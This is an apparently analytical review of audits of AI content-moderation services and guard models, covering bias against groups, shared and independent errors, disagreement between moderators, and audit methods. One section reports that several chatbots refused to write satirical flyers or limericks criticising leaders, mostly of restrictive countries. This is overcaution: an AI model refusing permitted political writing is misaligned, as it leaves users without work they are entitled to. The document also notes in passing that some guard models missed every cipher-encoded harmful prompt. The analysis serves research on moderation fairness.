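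The services differed more on other groups. Amazon's scores rose most for words referring to Muslims and Jews, but only in sentences that weren't hateful. OpenAI's service was the least sensitive to the swaps overall. The experiment couldn't test bias about disability, because the templates contained no words for disabled people and HateXplain had only 31 suitable sentences.

Most services gave lower scores to sentences about Latinos than to the versions about the dominant group. This apparent bias in Latinos' favour could mean that the services were trained on too few examples of hate against them. But the test replaced "latino" with "white man", so the word "white" may instead have raised the scores of the dominant-group versions. In the paper's example, "Being White is fun" averaged 0.33 across the services, compared with 0.31 when the word was "Black", 0.24 for "Latinx" and 0.21 for "Asian".

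In the third experiment, the researchers used SHAP to find which words contributed most to the services' false positives and false negatives on HateXplain and ToxiGen. SHAP hides different combinations of words in a post to estimate how much each word contributed to the score. For every service, a word for gay people or homosexuality was among the five that contributed most to false positives on at least one dataset. Cheerful words contributed to missed hate. "Lucky" was among the top five such words for OpenAI, Google and Perspective on ToxiGen.

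Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. The table gives the most relevant types as a share of each service's errors.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | | | |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
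| Slur or swear word used without hate | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| **False negatives** | | | | | |
| Implicit hate | 23% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 24% |

All five services had trouble with counter-speech and implicit hate. The evidence that they share a problem with reclaimed slurs is weaker, because the sampled errors from Google and Perspective included none. The percentages are shares of each service's own errors, so equal percentages can represent different numbers of errors. Counter-speech made up 9% of the false positives for both Google and Perspective, but Google had many more false positives, so it probably flagged much more counter-speech.

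Hartmann and colleagues mention only two posts that several services got wrong together. Both are example sentences that describe hateful topics, and every service except Perspective flagged them.

The audit is also going out of date. Perspective and the Microsoft service are closing, and OpenAI has a newer moderation model dated September 2024, a month after the last experiment ended. Some of the shared errors may have disappeared, and the replacements may share new ones.

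### How many posts could all five have got wrong?

The published error rates do set limits on the overlap. On HateXplain, the five false positive rates were 44.2%, 76.8%, 41.1%, 61.2% and 42.3%. If the errors were independent, all five services would have flagged the same permitted post about 3.6% of the time:

0.442 × 0.768 × 0.411 × 0.612 × 0.423 = 0.036

All five services wrongly flagged the same permitted post in at most 41.1% of cases, because OpenAI's service flagged only 41.1% of the permitted posts. The services correctly left up 55.8%, 23.2%, 58.9%, 38.8% and 57.7% of these posts. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least one service could have left up each post, and the rate of joint errors could be zero. The ratio of actual to expected joint errors could therefore be anything from 0 to about 11.

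The same calculation gives the following results for all four datasets, with a minimum of zero in each case. These results are calculated from the published error rates and are not findings of the audit.

| | Permitted posts flagged by all five, if independent | Highest possible share | Hateful posts missed by all five, if independent | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.005% | 3.3% | 0.002% | 1.8% |
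| HateXplain | 3.6% | 41.1% | 0.002% | 4.0% |
| SBIC | 0.04% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 22.4% |
| ToxiGen | 0.0003% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 33.2% |

(The last two figures for ToxiGen use OpenAI's false negative rate, which may be wrong.)

For pairs of services, the limits can be tighter. Google flagged 76.8% of the permitted posts in HateXplain and Microsoft flagged 61.2%, so their flags must have overlapped on at least 38% of the posts. Similarly, Microsoft's and Perspective's misses must have overlapped on at least 39% of the hateful posts in ToxiGen. These minimum overlaps matter to users, but they aren't evidence of correlation, because independent errors would have produced overlaps of 47% and 48%.

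We can also calculate the minimum share of permitted posts that a majority of the services wrongly flagged. The five rates for HateXplain add up to 265.6%, so the average permitted post got 2.656 wrongful flags. If a share x of the posts got three or more flags, the average could be at most 5x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + 3x, so x must be at least 21.9%. At the settings used in the audit, a majority vote among the five services would have wrongly removed more than a fifth of the permitted posts in HateXplain, however the errors were distributed.

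That result is severe, but HateXplain is a hard test, and its error rates are a poor guide to how often moderators err on ordinary platform content. Wrong labels in the dataset could also make services appear to share errors.

### A second set of services

Proebsting and colleagues also tested Perspective, OpenAI and Google, along with Llama Guard and a Claude model that followed Anthropic's written instructions for moderation. Their collection contained 543,859 comments, tweets and other texts of the kind researchers traditionally use to test moderators. It also had 23,722 texts meant to resemble generative AI output, nearly all summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers looked only at over-moderation.

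They used regressions to estimate how a text's subject affected its treatment, controlling for its length, its source and whether its group tag came from a slur or slang term. For Anthropic, Llama Guard and OpenAI, the regressions predicted whether the service would wrongly flag a permitted text. For Google and Perspective, which return only scores, the regressions predicted the score. The table shows whether texts about each group were more likely to be wrongly flagged, or scored higher, than otherwise similar texts. A dash means no statistically significant difference.

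| Text about | Anthropic | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Google | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Christian religions | More | More | More | More | More |
| Christians | Less | Less | More | More | More |
| Women | More | More | More | More | Less |
| Men | More | More | More | Less | More |
| Non-white people | More | More | More | Less | Less |
| White people | More | More | More | Less | More |
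| LGBT people | – | More | More | Less | More |
| Straight people | Less | – | – | Less | More |
| Disabled people | More | Less | Less | More | More |

The row for texts about non-Christian religions is the only one with the same result for all five services. The odds of a wrongful flag for these texts were about 3.1 times as high with OpenAI, 3.8 times with Anthropic and 5.4 times with Llama Guard. The effect on Google's scores was small. This is good evidence of a shared bias, although "non-Christian" is one of the study's merged groups. The results for LGBT people are more mixed than in the 2025 audit, with no significant effect for Anthropic and a slightly lower score from Google.

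A smaller test used only template sentences. It divided each group's false positive rate by the overall rate, or did the same with median scores for services without flags. For LGBT words, the ratio was 3.6 with both Perspective and OpenAI's flags, but only 0.9 with Llama Guard and 0.7 with Anthropic. On these sentences, Llama Guard and Anthropic's service, both built on general language models, didn't share the other two services' bias about LGBT people. Anthropic's had a different bias, with its highest ratio, 5.2, for white people.

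Perspective had the smallest disparities overall. Proebsting and colleagues suggest this is because Jigsaw has worked on the problem for years. Another possible reason is that 82% of the traditional texts came from a dataset that Jigsaw published, so Perspective may have been better suited to them. In the 2025 audit, Perspective also performed much better on Jigsaw's Civil Comments than on the other three datasets.

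For each service, the researchers also read 50 texts from each of the two collections that it had wrongly flagged or wrongly given a high score. In the traditional collection, politics came up in 42 of OpenAI's 50, 35 of Anthropic's, 26 of Llama Guard's and 25 of Google's, but only 6 of Perspective's. Among the film and television summaries and similar texts, violence came up in 24 to 32 of the 50 for every service except Llama Guard, where it came up in 11. Many were harmless accounts of shootings or other action scenes.

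Fictional violence may also explain some of the differences between groups. Anthropic's model wrongly flagged about 8% of permitted texts in the second collection, but about 25% of those about men. OpenAI's service flagged about 3% overall and, judging by its published ratio, about 15% of those about men. If films about men contain more fighting, both services could wrongly flag texts about men more often without reacting to words for men.

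When the services gave separate scores or flags for different kinds of harm, they often associated the same groups with the same harms. They were more likely to wrongly flag texts about disabled people for self-harm, texts about LGBT or straight people for sexual content, and texts about non-Christian religions for hate. A platform that acts on only some of these categories would therefore have only some of the biases.

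Proebsting and colleagues' public dataset contains all five services' responses to each text. Anyone could use it to count the permitted texts that several services wrongly flagged, after setting thresholds for Google's and Perspective's scores.

### Beyond English

Both audits used English texts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) examined eight languages. They drew 540,000 tweets from a complete record of one day on Twitter in September 2022, and three native speakers checked each tweet against Twitter's hate speech policy. An average of 0.29% of tweets per language were hateful.

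The researchers tested Perspective's score for attacks on identity and up to five popular open classifiers per language on random samples of these tweets. They measured average precision, which summarises how well a classifier ranks hateful tweets above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of tweets that are hateful, roughly 0.003 here. Perspective did best in all eight languages.

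| | Average precision of Perspective | Open classifiers tested |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.31 | 2 |
| Spanish | 0.28 | 2 |
| Portuguese | 0.21 | 1 |
| German | 0.12 | 5 |
| English | 0.11 | 5 |
| Arabic | 0.08 | 2 |
| Indonesian | 0.08 | 1 |
| Turkish | 0.02 | 1 |

The three non-European languages, counting Turkish as one, have the lowest average precision. But English does worse than French, Spanish, Portuguese and German despite having more resources, so a lack of training data can't be the whole explanation. Average precision also depends on how common hate is, but that probably doesn't explain the low value in Turkish, because annotators found 192 hateful tweets in the Turkish samples and only 114 in English samples of the same size. Turkish annotators also agreed with one another more than those in any other language, so unclear labels are an unlikely cause.

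Results also varied within English. The best classifier's average precision was 0.28 for tweets from India, 0.10 for Kenya, 0.07 for the United States and 0.05 for Nigeria. India's samples contained more than twice as many hateful tweets as those of the other countries, which probably explains part of its higher score.

The study included only languages with at least one public academic dataset of hate speech, so it can't show how moderators perform in the languages with the least training data.

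The number of available classifiers affects how correlated moderators' errors are. When the researchers made their selection in August 2024, they found only one eligible open classifier each for Indonesian, Portuguese and Turkish. A single research group had made the Indonesian and Portuguese classifiers, and one for each of the other languages except Turkish. Once Perspective closes, sites in these languages that want a ready-made classifier will have few to choose from and may well end up with the same one. They could use general language models instead, but those have problems too.

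Tonneau and colleagues gave one of these, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a definition of hate speech and asked it to classify each tweet. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but its precision was very low, so most of the tweets it flagged weren't hateful, even though its instructions excluded general profanity and merely offensive posts.

A moderator with a low false positive rate can still have low precision if hateful posts are rare. Suppose 290 of 100,000 tweets are hateful, and a moderator catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. It would flag 261 hateful tweets and 997 permitted ones, so its precision would be 21%. On a dataset with equal numbers of hateful and permitted posts, like most of those in the 2025 audit, the same moderator's precision would be 99%. Audits on balanced data can therefore make a service look much more suitable for automatic removal than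 it is.

The classifiers often confused profanity with hate. Averaged across languages, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of hate scores were offensive but not aimed at a protected group. Other false positives quoted or mentioned hate without endorsing it, as in the English audits. These results show that the same confusions recur across languages. They don't show that several classifiers misjudge the same tweets, because the researchers used only the best classifier for each language.

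Twitter mostly erred by leaving hateful tweets up. Five months after the tweets were posted, only 20.4% of the hateful ones had disappeared, and users may have deleted some of those themselves. After the researchers controlled for other features of the tweets and accounts, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets and adult content was 17 points more likely, but there was no clear difference for hate speech. The researchers couldn't see which models or people at Twitter had reviewed a tweet, so the results don't show how much of this was due to AI.

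The classifiers were more useful for deciding what people should review. About half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. In a simulation, as many human moderators as Twitter reported having would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. But if several platforms use the same classifier to rank posts for review, reviewers on all of them will miss the hateful posts that it ranks too low.

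### Do refusals to write political criticism count?

Platforms increasingly build moderators on general language models, so how those models handle political speech could affect what people are allowed to post. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's moderation decisions, tested this indirectly in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, it collected 13,524 responses from ten models made by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to requests about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

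When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the others. For both groups, they refused 41% of requests for political opinions and more than 90% of requests for violent satire or arguments for violence.

The pattern wasn't common to all ten models. For flyers and limericks, the refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 16% for the permissive places to 59% for the restrictive ones, and that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose from 0% to 30%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused about as often for both, at 23% and 24%, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash never refused. (A separate table about Taiwan contradicts some of these figures, apparently because its labels for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models are in the wrong order.)

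The Board asked for each flyer five times. For some leaders, its published counts let readers compare three models on the same request.

| Refusals out of five requests for a flyer criticising | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Xi Jinping of China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
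| Recep Tayyip Erdogan of Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te of Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump of the United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III of the United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models from three companies usually refused to criticise the Thai king and Xi, and never refused to criticise Trump or King Charles. They treated Erdogan and Lai differently. The audits of moderation services lack this kind of comparison, which matches several models' responses to the same request. The Oversight Board could not determine whether the pattern came from training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. Some refusals mentioned local laws, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause.

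Refusing to write a flyer is also different from deciding to remove one. An AI moderator gets a finished post and a platform's rules, and a model that won't write a flyer may still recognise that the rules permit it. The Board also switched off the cloud providers' content filters, which resemble AI moderators much more than the tested models do. Testing whether the refusals carry over into moderation would require giving the same models finished flyers about all ten places and asking whether a written policy allows them.

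## How much do moderators disagree, and does that refute convergence?

AI moderators often judge the same text very differently. This is the strongest evidence against convergence, because an author whose post is removed by one model may be able to publish it on a platform that uses another. But two moderators can disagree often and still both be wrong about many of the same posts, so the kind of disagreement matters as much as the amount.

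### Seven systems and 125 groups

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) sent the same 1,336,750 sentences to seven systems. Three were moderation services from OpenAI, Mistral and Jigsaw (Perspective). The other four were general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society" and usually a mild or violent incitement. The remaining sentences were friendly or neutral.

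On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The systems' scores were closer together for groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation than for groups defined by class, education or interests (such as animal rights activists).

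| Type of group | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 | 0.194 |
| Gender | 0.769 | 0.223 |
| Race | 0.786 | 0.231 |
| Class | 0.576 | 0.296 |
| Education | 0.557 | 0.311 |
| Interests | 0.500 | 0.311 |

Part of this pattern arises because scores can't exceed 1, which leaves them less room to vary when the average is high. The largest possible standard deviation is about 0.38 for an average of 0.822 and 0.5 for an average of 0.5. The actual standard deviation is 51% of the maximum for sexual orientation and 62% for interests, so a smaller difference remains after accounting for this limit.

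The wording of the instructions doesn't explain the disagreement. When Fasching and Lelkes tried ten different prompts on 1,000 sentences, each language model's answers hardly changed, and the differences between models persisted.

The scores are hard to compare because the moderation services return a confidence that the text breaks a rule, whereas the researchers asked the language models to rate hatefulness from 1 to 10. A system that is certain a sentence is moderately hateful could give it a very high score under the first method and a middling one under the second. The systems also turn scores into decisions differently. From the pattern of flags, Fasching and Lelkes estimated that OpenAI's service flags text above 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.629. The language models' cut-offs varied with the group the sentence named.

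Some of the clearest disagreements were over friendly sentences. Most systems gave friendly sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise for Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. When a friendly sentence used a slur for Black people, Claude averaged between 0.855 and 0.998, depending on the slur, and OpenAI's service averaged between 0.018 and 0.142.

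In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching called it "highly likely" that large platforms were using or considering these or similar systems. The platforms don't say which models they use, and the language models in the study are now several generations old.

### Guard models with opposite errors

More recent models also err in opposite directions. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models, which are classifiers that screen what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots write. It used 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, along with the reasoning and replies four language models produced in response.

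Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 had much higher false positive rates than false negative rates. Six models had the opposite imbalance, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, LlamaGuard-1, the larger version of LlamaGuard-3, and LlamaGuard-4. Meta made all the LlamaGuard models, so two platforms using different versions of the same company's moderator may still make different kinds of errors.

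But three of these models failed completely on the same part of the test, in which the prompts were disguised with ciphers or other encodings. LlamaGuard-1, WildGuard and Octopus come from different developers and have different base models, yet each had an F1 score of exactly zero on these prompts, which means each missed every harmful one.

The test is only indirect evidence about moderation. It contains no social media posts, and an "error" mostly means disagreeing with the majority vote of three other language models, which supplied the labels.

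### Forty copies of one model

Models can disagree even when they have the same developer, architecture and training data. Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give different answers on individual cases. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, 2024) measured it with small language models. They trained 40 copies of one toxicity classifier on the same 4,601 examples, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the model's final layer and the order of the examples. They discarded five copies that performed worse than a published reference model by more than a set margin.

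Across four datasets combined, at least two of the remaining 35 copies gave conflicting decisions on 34% of posts, but the average pair disagreed on only 8.3%. The first figure is much higher because a post counts towards it even if only one copy differs from the rest. On a typical contested post, about 5 copies disagreed with the other 30, so a random pair would disagree about a quarter of the time, and a quarter of 34% is roughly 8.3%.

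The first figure can only grow as more copies are added, so the second is a better guide to what would happen if two platforms each used one copy. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly argues that, in predicting reoffending, the severity of multiplicity depends on how much the models' predictions overlap as well as on how many equally good models exist. It adds that the problem may be much milder than a worst-case analysis suggests.

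Gomez and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second classifier, keeping 16 of 20 copies. At least two copies conflicted on 24% of posts, and the average pair disagreed on 6.9%. For both classifiers, conflicts were more common on posts attacking LGBTQ people than on sexist posts. They also occurred on posts that human annotators had labelled unanimously, so ambiguity to people can't explain all of them. (Whether such arbitrary decisions are wrong in themselves is a separate question.)

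### The same ranking with different decisions

Just as different thresholds can hide a flaw that two models share, so can different scores under the same threshold. Suppose two platforms have the same rules and both remove posts that score above 0.55:

| Post | Do the rules allow it? | Moderator A | Moderator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat against a neighbour | No | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Gay man's joke with a reclaimed slur | Yes | 0.8 | 0.5 |
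| Gay woman's account of abuse she received | Yes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Coded insult to immigrants | No | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bread recipe | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Moderator A removes the first three posts and moderator B removes only the threat, so they disagree about two of the five posts. But they rank all five in the same order, with both permitted posts by gay people above the coded insult. If B's platform lowered its threshold to 0.35, the two moderators would make the same decisions. On either platform, any threshold low enough to remove the coded insult would also remove both permitted posts.

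The disagreement still helps the two gay users, who can post on B's platform. But the disagreement depends on a setting that the platform could change at any time, for example after a scandal about abuse it failed to remove.

Some of the variation that Fasching and Lelkes found may be of this kind. They published average scores from six systems for hateful sentences that were identical except for the target, which was either "woke people" or Christians.

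| | Woke people | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

The scores differ greatly between systems, but all six scored the sentences about Christians higher. This may not be a bias, because many platforms' rules protect religion but not political outlook. It does show that systems with very different scores can still give more protection to the same group. Two groups are too few to show how common this is.

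Different thresholds can't explain all of the disagreement, because the systems also rank some content differently. Claude gave higher average scores to friendly sentences with anti-Black slurs (at least 0.855) than to hateful sentences about woke people (0.538). OpenAI's service did the reverse, giving the friendly sentences at most 0.142 and the hateful ones 0.417. For sentences with these average scores, any threshold that separated the two kinds would make Claude remove only the friendly sentence and OpenAI's service remove only the hateful one, so the systems could make the same decisions only by removing both or keeping both.

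The opposite errors in *TRACE* are less informative, because an overly strict guard model and an overly lenient one could rank texts in nearly the same order and differ mainly in their thresholds. Wu and colleagues found large differences in overall performance. On prompts, for example, F1 scores ranged from 40% for LlamaGuard-1 to 91% for the larger PolyGuard model. But we would need to compare the models' scores on individual texts to know how much of the difference lies in their rankings.

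### How much shared error can disagreement hide?

When moderators have only two choices and follow the same rules, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Adding their error rates therefore counts each disagreement once and each joint error twice. With e₁ and e₂ as the error rates and d as the share of posts on which the moderators disagree, the joint error rate is:

J = (e₁ + e₂ − d) ÷ 2

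This formula makes it possible to estimate joint error from Gomez and colleagues' figures, although they didn't report it. On DynaHate, a dataset whose makers wrote posts to fool hate-speech models, the reference model was 58.1% accurate and the average pair of copies disagreed on 8.4% of posts. Assume that the copies erred as often as the reference model, on 41.9% of posts. Then:

J = (41.9% + 41.9% − 8.4%) ÷ 2 = 37.7%

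Two copies would thus both be wrong on about 38% of posts. If their errors were independent and their error rate were the same, they would both be wrong on 18% of posts and disagree on about 49%, nearly six times as often as the actual copies did.

All 35 copies gave the wrong answer on at least 7.8% of DynaHate posts. Their overall error rate was 41.9%, and they disagreed with one another on 34.1% of posts. Even if every answer to the contested posts had been wrong, which is impossible when the copies disagree, those answers would account for only 34.1 percentage points of the error. The remaining 7.8 points must come from posts that every copy got wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance of all 35 failing on a given post would be practically zero.

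Shared leniency could explain the pairwise figure even if the copies had no tendency to miss the same posts. The researchers count 43.7% of DynaHate posts as toxic. If each copy missed about 93% of these and wrongly flagged about 2% of the rest, independently of the other copies, the average pair would still disagree on about 8.4% of posts and err together on about 38%. But at least two of the 35 copies would then disagree on about 73% of posts, rather than the observed 34%. The copies must therefore also have tended to fail on the same posts.

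On ToxiGen, the dataset used for training, the calculation doesn't need to assume equal error rates, because the paper gives the copies' average accuracy on test posts. The 40 copies averaged 85.0% accuracy, and the average pair disagreed on 6.9% of posts. On average, both copies in a pair were therefore wrong on about 11.5% of posts, compared with 2.3% if their errors were independent. A shared tendency to be lenient or strict can't explain this gap. If 42.5% of the test posts were toxic, as in the whole dataset, errors that were independent within the toxic and non-toxic posts would make both copies wrong on at most 5.3% of posts.

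On ToxiGen, another randomly chosen copy also made about three quarters of the average copy's errors. That isn't surprising for models that differ only in their random seed, and it doesn't show how often services from different companies fail together. But the experiment can be relevant to both sides of the argument, because the copies made conflicting decisions on a third of posts but also shared many of their errors.

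### Do real posts give the same picture?

Sentences built from templates may exaggerate disagreement. Few people write that Klan members are awesome to be around, and moderators may differ more on such odd combinations than on ordinary posts. Because the templates reuse the same phrases, one system's quirk can also affect thousands of sentences. But templates leave out irony, quotation and local slang, which moderators might disagree on more or might all misread in the same way.

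*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky. General language models were given the same written policy and asked for one label per post. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had labelled, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement was higher on the other posts. Some disagreements were only about the category, such as whether a post was "sexual" or "porn", but others were about whether a post was rude or acceptable.

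Two specialised safety classifiers disagreed much more under the same policy. LlamaGuard-4 flagged 55% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, and Mistral's Shieldstral flagged 96%. The general Llama and Mistral models paired with them for comparison flagged 92% and 93%, so the specialised training seems to have caused the difference.

The general models were usually right, but they also flagged most of the posts that Bluesky had apparently labelled by mistake. Human annotators judged that about 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled didn't need a label. Given the full policy, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 each flagged roughly 65% to 75% of these posts, as calculated from their published precision and recall. In a random sample of Bluesky posts, they wrongly flagged only about 1% to 4% of the acceptable ones.

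So the language models tended to repeat the errors of a deployed moderation service. One possible reason is that the posts Bluesky mislabelled are probably harder to label than random ones. Another is that the policy the models received included rules from Hive, the company whose software automates six of Bluesky's nine main labels, so the models may have picked up Hive's definitions. Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether the errors affected some groups more than others.

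A smaller study of Bluesky found errors that mostly ran in the same direction. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, gave seven language models the platform's definitions of rudeness, intolerance and threats. The models agreed with Bluesky's labels on 84% to 98% of posts. On posts about which the human raters were unanimous, all seven models wrongly flagged at most 2% of acceptable posts as intolerant or threatening, but five of them missed a substantially larger share of the real violations. For rudeness, the models more often erred by flagging acceptable posts. (The paper's abstract states the opposite pattern, but these are the figures in its results section.)

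Some of this agreement may come from a shared content filter. Chou and colleagues accessed GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok 4 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which has its own filter. In the test for threats, the filter flagged between 255 and 324 posts for each model, and the researchers counted each flag as a "yes" from the model. Models from two developers can therefore appear to agree because Azure's filter flagged the same post.

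### Which disagreements count against convergence?

The best evidence against convergence comes from moderators that rank the same content in opposite orders. Claude and OpenAI's service do this with praise that contains a slur and hostility that doesn't, and changing a threshold would not remove that difference. Someone who uses a reclaimed slur could benefit from the difference, but the tests used constructed sentences, so they don't show how often this happens with real posts.

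If two moderators rank posts similarly but make different decisions, the difference counts against convergence only while their platforms' settings differ. It gives users an alternative for now, but the underlying models may still share a bias. If both platforms remove a post, disagreement about the category of violation doesn't help the user.

Random differences between copies of a model lead one copy to keep some posts that another wrongly removes. But in the experiment by Gomez and colleagues, the copies shared most of their errors. Their disagreements are therefore weak evidence that moderators fail independently, particularly when the copies share training data and labels.

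Together, the results refute the strong claim that AI moderators make the same decision about nearly every post. They don't refute the narrower claim that some posts are misjudged by almost every moderator, which we would also expect given the weaknesses commercial services share. To test the narrower claim, a study has to compare disagreement with error rates.

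## Which audit designs detect a bias that several moderators share?

To find posts that nearly every moderator misjudges, an auditor needs each moderator's answer to the same posts and a reliable record of which answers are right. Fasching and Lelkes collected the answers but had no such record. Hartmann and colleagues had both but published only totals for each service. Researchers use six main designs, and with most of them, an auditor who kept every answer could count the errors that moderators share.

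| Design | Does it show group bias? | Does it show joint errors post by post? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates by group on labelled posts | Yes | Yes, if the auditor keeps every answer | Wrong labels, or harder posts about some groups |
| Functional tests | Yes, for the groups included | Yes, if the auditor keeps every answer | Finds only weaknesses that someone thought to test |
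| Counterfactual swaps | Yes, without labels | Some of them | Misses errors on both versions of a sentence |
| Full factorial sentence sets | Yes, including combinations of group and phrase | Only with labels | Artificial sentences |
| Word attribution | Suggests which words matter | Not by itself | Doesn't prove a cause |
| Retraining experiments | Yes | Yes, if the auditor keeps every answer | Works only on models the auditor can train |

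### Labelled posts

Error rates by group are comparable only if the labels are right and the posts about each group are about equally hard to judge. Posts in existing datasets can differ a lot between groups. Hartmann and colleagues searched HateXplain for sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups and found that annotators had labelled 85% of those sentences as hate speech. That leaves few permitted sentences for measuring over-moderation.

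A dataset's definition of hate speech may also differ from a platform's rules. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore matched 7,704 examples to the 41 hate-speech rules Facebook had in November 2022. One rule bans offers to change people's sexual orientation. Annotators found only three examples in existing datasets, so the team added more by hand or with GPT-3. The researchers then tested Perspective, OpenAI's service and two open models. All except OpenAI's generally did badly on examples that the rules permit.

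The four moderators judged the same examples under the same rules, so an auditor could use their stored answers to count joint errors for each rule. But the researchers had picked permitted examples that closely resembled hateful ones, so the count would be a poor guide to joint errors on ordinary posts.

### Functional tests

A functional test checks one ability, using short sentences with a clear right answer. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) has 29 such tests, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate, and 11 cover permitted speech that resembles it. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". The suite has 3,728 cases, covers seven groups, and includes only sentences whose label at least four of five annotators confirmed.

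The researchers tested Perspective, a commercial service called SiftNinja, and two versions of the BERT language model that they had trained on different collections of tweets. On sentences that differed only in the group they named, Perspective's accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for each of the seven groups. An audit limited to those sentences would have found almost no group bias in Perspective, but it also wrongly flagged every sentence in which speakers reclaimed either of two slurs for gay men.

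The HateCheck paper doesn't report joint errors, but its results for reclaimed slurs are detailed enough to work out most of them. The table converts the published percentages into the number of permitted sentences each model wrongly flagged.

| Reclaimed word | Sentences | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur for Black people | 19 | 2 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 2 |
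| Two slurs for gay men | 32 | 32 | 30 | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| "Queer" | 15 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 0 to 3 |
| "Bitch" | 15 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 49 | 54 | 58 | 66 | 32 to 35 |

All four models flagged at least 32 of the 81 sentences, compared with the roughly 19 expected if their errors were independent. The choice of word accounts for nearly all of the excess, because errors that were independent among sentences containing the same word would produce about 33. The models therefore seem to have failed together because they reacted to the same slurs, which is the shared bias an auditor would look for.

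This is direct evidence of joint errors, but it is limited because the sentences are short and artificial, two of the four models share a base model, and the tests took place in December 2020 and January 2021.

A large overlap in errors isn't always evidence of correlation. Both BERT models and Perspective misjudged most sentences of the type "No Muslim deserves to die", with error rates of 87%, 88% and 96%. Given those rates, all three must have misjudged at least 71% of the same sentences, but they would be expected to share 74% even if their errors were independent.

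Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. Later suites extend the method to more languages and kinds of sentence:

- Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual HateCheck*, had native speakers write cases in ten languages.
- Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*, had GPT-3.5 write more realistic English sentences, then used a second model to filter them.
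- Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, covered four languages of Southeast Asia, building on SGHateCheck, an earlier suite for Singapore.

| Suite | Languages | Tests | Cases | Checks on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | English | 29 | 3,728 | Five annotators per case |
| Multilingual HateCheck | Ten, from Arabic to Spanish | 25 to 27 per language | 36,582 | Three native speakers per case |
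| GPT-HateCheck | English | 24 | 4,731 | A second model, with people checking quality |
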